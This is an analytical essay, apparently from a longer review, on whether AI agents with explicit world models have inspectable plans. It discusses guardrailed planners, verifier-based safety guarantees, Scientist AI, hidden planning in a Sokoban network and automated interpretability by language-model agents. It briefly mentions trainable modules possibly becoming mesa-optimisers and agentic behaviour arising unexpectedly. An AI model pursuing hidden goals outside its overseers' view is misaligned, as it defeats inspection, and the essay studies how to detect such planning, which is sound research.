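In 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed an architecture for autonomous machines. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes six separate modules and a world model that the machine learns for itself and uses to predict, reason and plan. LeCun (2026) still builds the design around this model in lecture slides. The agent searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted results meet a task objective, and guardrail objectives impose safety constraints on the search. In slides for a Harvard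 talk, LeCun (2024) called for systems that are "controllable & safe" by design instead of by fine-tuning.

That is a claim about control, which does not require a readable plan. In the slides, the world model predicts a sequence of state representations, which are lists of numbers. A program can score these against a guardrail even if no person can interpret them. But someone still has to check that the score tracks the harm the guardrail is supposed to prevent, which is harder if nobody can tell what the numbers represent.

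Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) use a world model differently in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their world model predicts how an AI system's outputs will affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm. They argue that people must be able to trust the world model, so it "ideally should be interpretable and understandable". But the guarantee could hold even if the AI system itself remained uninterpretable.

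Here the verifier uses a world model, and the agent doesn't need to contain one. For example, the rules of Sokoban are an exact world model. A verifier could use them to check every push the DRC is about to make and block any that would put a box in a corner without a target. This would guarantee that the DRC never makes such a push, without anyone reading the network's activations, but it wouldn't reveal where the agent intends to take the boxes.

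Outside games, the world model will contain errors. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a guarantee can allow for them. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If each step has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of making no errors is 74% over 30 steps and 30% over 120, so guarantees over many steps need very accurate models. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists verifiable world models as a research direction and notes that they "remain challenging to construct".

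*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI. Its world model generates theories about causes and effects, and a separate neural network, the inference machine, uses them to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. According to the paper, the theories should be in "human-interpretable form", partly because the system favours short ones. The paper also says that the inference machine's quick answers will generally be uninterpretable, much as a physicist who knows the relevant laws may still answer by intuition.

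The proposal uses the game of Go to illustrate its claim that a world model can be much simpler than the machinery that draws conclusions from it. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network. The example also implies that most of the complexity may be in the part people can't read. Scientist AI is meant to answer questions without pursuing goals, so it is not intended to be a planning agent. Its designers acknowledge that agentic behaviour could still arise unexpectedly, or that a user could create it by repeatedly asking what an agent would do and carrying out the answers.

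### Planning outside the labelled parts

The second view rests on the fact that training adjusts any weights that help earn reward, whatever the designers called the part of the network that contains them. If looking ahead earns more reward, training may build it into any part with enough capacity. The best evidence comes from Taufeeque and colleagues, who found part of a transition model in a network trained to predict nothing about its environment except reward.

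The same reasoning applies to agents that do have a world model. The LessWrong discussion *Yann LeCun, A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* notes that LeCun's agent is an optimiser by design, so a well-specified cost module might give it the intended goal. An inspector would then know where to find the objective, whereas nobody has found the DRC's objective as a separate component. But the discussion also raises the question of whether the trainable modules (the critic, world model and actor) could themselves become mesa-optimisers.

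It is still an open question whether an agent's architecture shows how transparent the agent is. Hamrick and colleagues' Sokoban agent, which has a small DRC as its dynamics function, would be a good test case.

The weakness of this view is that model-free networks can contain plans but may not usually do so. Researchers found that the cheese-seeking maze network represents a goal and the foraging agent represents a position, but they found no route in either. Nobody examined these networks as thoroughly as the DRC, so they could still contain plans. Even so, the results suggest that an inspector should not assume every capable policy contains one.

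### A matter of cost and degree

The third view is hard to attribute to a particular author. A scale proposed by Dalrymple and colleagues comes closest to it. They rank ways of obtaining a world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

- Level 0 has no world model and leaves assumptions about the world implicit in the training data and the system.
- Level 1 uses a trained black-box simulator.
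- Level 2 uses a learned generator of causal models, which people can test against models from the scientific literature.
- Level 3 uses causal models that human experts have fully audited.
- Level 4 uses models that someone has formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws.
- Level 5 again has no world model, because the safety specification covers every possible world.

On this scale, the original MuZero would probably be at level 1 and the DRC at level 0. They are one level apart because MuZero has a world model, and two or three further levels depend on whether people can test, audit or verify the model. The scale ranks the basis for a safety guarantee, not how readable an agent's plan is, so it supports the third view only by analogy.

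Dalrymple and colleagues also expect a trade-off between readability and accuracy in some cases. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate. They suggest having the model list a set of things people might do and requiring the safety property to hold for all of them. This keeps the model readable, but an inspector would learn less from it about what would actually happen.

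### Four questions about a plan

An agent's plan can be transparent in some ways and not others. An inspector can ask whether its location is known in advance, whether the plan is in terms a person understands, whether it leaves out moves, alternatives or consequences, and whether it determines what the agent does.

The table lists answers to these questions for four kinds of agent. Agents of the first kind, such as the version of MuZero that Chung and colleagues tested, search a model trained to predict whole observations. "No evidence" means the studies of that kind of agent do not settle the question.

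| Agent | Location known in advance? | In terms a person understands? | Complete? | Governs the action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with a reconstructing model | Yes, in the simulated lines | Mostly, though predicted images can omit small objects | No evidence on whether its other networks hold further plans | The search picks the move; no evidence on how much the model's predictions matter |
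| MuZero-type planner | Yes, in the search tree | Moves yes, positions only through an imperfect decoder | No, the model may omit anything that does not affect reward | Partly, and it varies by task |
| Sokoban DRC | No, researchers had to find it | Yes, once found, as directions on squares | No, 21 of 96 channels have no label and the order of moves is only rough | Largely, since edits to the plan usually change the move |
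| Leela's policy network | No | Partly, as landing squares in selected puzzles | No evidence for ordinary positions | Sometimes, but not in forgotten puzzles |

The architecture settles only the first question, by showing that two of the four agents have a known place to look. The answers to the other questions don't divide the agents the same way. Once researchers had found the DRC's plan, they could read it more easily than the positions in an ordinary MuZero's tree. Even the "yes" for MuZero applies only to the search, not to the policy network that guides it.

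The answers also depend on the task and on how much researchers have studied each agent. Researchers have analyzed Leela's weights far less than the DRC's, so some of the poor answers for Leela may reflect missing research. The answers for the reconstructing planner come mostly from small games with simple images and might be worse for an agent that acts on video of a busy street.

### "No world model, so no plans"

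If planning means what Bush and colleagues take it to mean, an agent without a separate world model can still plan. The DRC is an example. It has no such model, but it forms routes, drops some because they run into obstacles, and acts on those that remain.

A defender of the inference could answer that the DRC does have a world model, in the kernels that encode how a push moves a box. The rule would then be that an agent with no model of any kind, separate or hidden, cannot plan. This may well be true, since it is hard to see how a network could predict what its actions will do without representing something about how the environment works. But an inspector can't apply this rule by reading a diagram of the architecture, because finding out whether there is a hidden model requires the kind of investigation that the original inference was supposed to make unnecessary.

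The absence of a world model can still be some evidence against planning, especially in a small network that does little computation before each action. It is unclear how strong this evidence is. Researchers picked Sokoban and the DRC because they expected to find planning there, so the published cases are little evidence of how often ordinary model-free agents plan.

### "A world model, so readable plans"

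The second inference also requires that people can understand the model and that the agent uses it to make the decision. An agent at the fork could have a world model that draws perfect pictures of both corridors, and a policy that turns right from habit without using the model. With both corridors open, the model predicts a return of 2 on the left and 7 on the right. An inspector who looks at these pictures will expect the agent to turn right, and it does, so the inspector has no reason to suspect that the pictures had nothing to do with the choice.

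Now a wall blocks the right corridor. The pictures show the wall, so the inspector expects the agent to turn left, but it turns right. The world model is intelligible and accurate throughout. Only the second premise is false, and watching the agent in ordinary mazes would not have revealed the error.

An inspector can test the second premise by changing the model's predictions. When both corridors are open, the inspector could make the model predict a wall on the right. If the agent then turns left, its choice depends on the model, at least in that maze. This test is the equivalent of activation patching for an explicit planner. It should be easier than patching a hidden planner, because the inspector already knows which output to change.

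Designs differ in whether people can understand the model's predictions and whether the agent chooses its actions by searching the model. In LeCun's architecture, the agent is meant to choose its actions by searching the model, but the representations it predicts may not be intelligible. Dreamer's predictions come closer to being intelligible, but its policy acts without searching the model. In Scientist AI, people could read the theories, but a neural network would produce the answers.

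Even when both premises hold, a readable plan can be wrong about the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that optimising against an overconfident model can lead to "false treasures", rewards that exist in the model but not in reality. Someone reading a plan based on such a model would still learn what the agent is going to try, but would get a false idea of what will happen.

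### The case for building the model in

The best reply for the architectural view is that the DRC takes far more work to interpret than MuZero, whose search tree is available at every move without any research. Five years passed between the first report of planning-like behaviour in the DRC and the first probe studies, and the analysis of the weights followed in 2025 and 2026. Even after all this work by specialists on a small network that plays a simple game, Taufeeque and colleagues still describe their account as a partial reverse-engineering.

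The argument is stronger for larger models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. The survey warns that this gap may widen as models grow. If a tiny Sokoban network took years to understand, an inspector can hardly expect to understand each new version of a large system before its release.

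The dates overstate the work involved, though, because researchers did not work on the problem continuously during the first five years. Inspecting a second network also takes less work than inspecting the first. Taufeeque and colleagues labelled their first network's channels by hand, then devised a simple automatic method based on how well each channel predicts later moves. It gave similar results on four more networks with the same design. Those networks played the same game, however, and the Sokoban labels had already failed when Bush and colleagues tried them on Mini PacMan.

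The comparison also leaves out the effort of making a world model intelligible. Sokoban requires little, because a picture of the board contains everything that matters. For a system that deals with people or an economy, building a model that experts can audit may be a research programme of its own. The reply is therefore a good argument for designing agents with readable models where that is feasible, and for expecting hidden planners to take a lot of work to inspect. It doesn't justify either inference, and it fits the view that the difference is a matter of effort and degree.

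### Checking a policy for hidden planning

An inspector with limited resources can start with less demanding tests of a model-free policy and continue only as far as the decision requires. The methods used on the DRC suggest an order for these tests.

Testing an agent with *thinking steps* requires little more than a working copy of the agent and enough episodes to detect a gain. In FAR AI's network, the gain on medium levels was 4.7 percentage points. With 1,000 separate levels in each condition, the difference would have a standard error of about 1.8 points, small enough to detect a gain of this size. With 100 levels in each, it would be almost 6 points, and the inspector could easily miss the gain. Using the same levels in both conditions would make the test more sensitive.

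The test does not work on a network without memory, such as Leela's, or in an environment where the agent can't pause before acting. A small gain doesn't rule out planning in a recurrent network, as the DRC(1,9) showed, and a large gain is only a reason to examine the network's internals.

*Probes* take little compute to train but require a good guess about what the network stores. Probes for a list of the Sokoban agent's next actions found little, so a negative result may only mean that the inspector chose the wrong label. Researchers need to compare a positive result with the results of probes trained on the agent's input. Barez and colleagues urge care about what researchers conclude from the mere presence of information in a network. In the DRC, for example, Taufeeque and colleagues found that earlier probes had put weight on both the path channels and channels that only correlated with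 the plan.

Interventions take more work because the inspector has to build situations in which the agent has at least two workable options, then edit its activations to push it towards one it would not otherwise choose. The inspector also needs to test random edits of the same size as a control. Before the agent moves, the inspector should decode the plan again to check that the edit changed more of the plan than the next step.

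*Analysis of the weights* comes last because it needs specialists to trace how one part of the network acts on another. For the DRC, this check explained how the network drops a blocked route and why long plans fade. An inspector needs this level of detail to predict how a planner will fail in untested conditions, or to find out whether it compares outcomes at all.

An inspector who only wants to forecast the agent's next few moves can skip these checks and run the agent in an accurate simulator, if one is available.

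### Automating the inspection

The effort these checks take depends partly on who does them. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested whether AI agents could rediscover the findings about emergent planning by themselves. They used Station, an environment in which several agents choose research directions, run experiments and write papers for one another. Each run had six agents based on commercial language models and lasted 300 rounds. The agents received the research question, the Sokoban environment and a trained network, but had no access to the web or to the original paper by Bush and colleagues.

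Before the runs, Du and Chung divided the paper's main results into 11 findings. A language model then judged which findings each final report stated and supported with evidence. Its judgements matched those of one of the original paper's authors in 64 of 66 sample cases. The table gives the average share of findings recovered over three runs. The last column gives the best result in each row from the four other automated set-ups.

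| Kind of finding | Number | Station, 300 rounds | Station, first 100 rounds | Best other set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | 4 | 99.1% | 99.1% | 52.8% |
| How plans form and change | 4 | 63.9% | 52.8% | 8.3% |
| Interventions | 3 | 60.5% | 63.0% | 0% |
| All | 11 | 75.8% | 72.4% | 19.2% |

A full run took about 44 hours of experiments on average and produced between 7.5 and 9 million tokens of output. The first 100 rounds recovered nearly as much with less than half the tokens. For someone inspecting a network of this size, that is far less effort than several years of specialist work, which weakens the best defense of the architectural view.

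Recovery fell as the work moved beyond probing, roughly in the order of the checks. Station's agents usually found suitable things to probe but had trouble using them for interventions or deeper explanations. They did not discover that the network builds routes from both ends. Agents in the other set-ups often chose unsuitable probing targets, which hindered all their later work. This supports the view that most of the effort in probing goes into working out what to look for.

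In Station, a supervising agent makes the others stay with a research direction for at least 60 rounds, and each agent must periodically review its own work as an outside expert would. Without these two mechanisms, the agents recovered 57.9% of the findings instead of 75.8%, with a pronounced drop for interventions. The agents still spent much of their effort on minor questions. An author of the original paper rated 24 of their proposals that went beyond its findings and gave three quarters of them only 1 or 2 points out of 5.

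The 44-hour figure is not a reliable estimate of how long it would take to inspect an unknown agent. Some of the language models may have seen the original paper in training, as Du and Chung acknowledge, though the other set-ups used the same models and recovered little. Chung also co-wrote the original paper, so an independent replication would be useful. More importantly, the language-model agents started with the right question and a network already known to plan. The 11 findings also excluded the analysis of weights, which is the most demanding check.

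The score also counts true findings without subtracting false ones. An inspector needs to know how often such a system would report a plan in a network that has none, which this experiment could not measure. A useful follow-up would give Station a mixture of networks, including some trained to imitate a fixed set of local rules, without telling the agents which were which.
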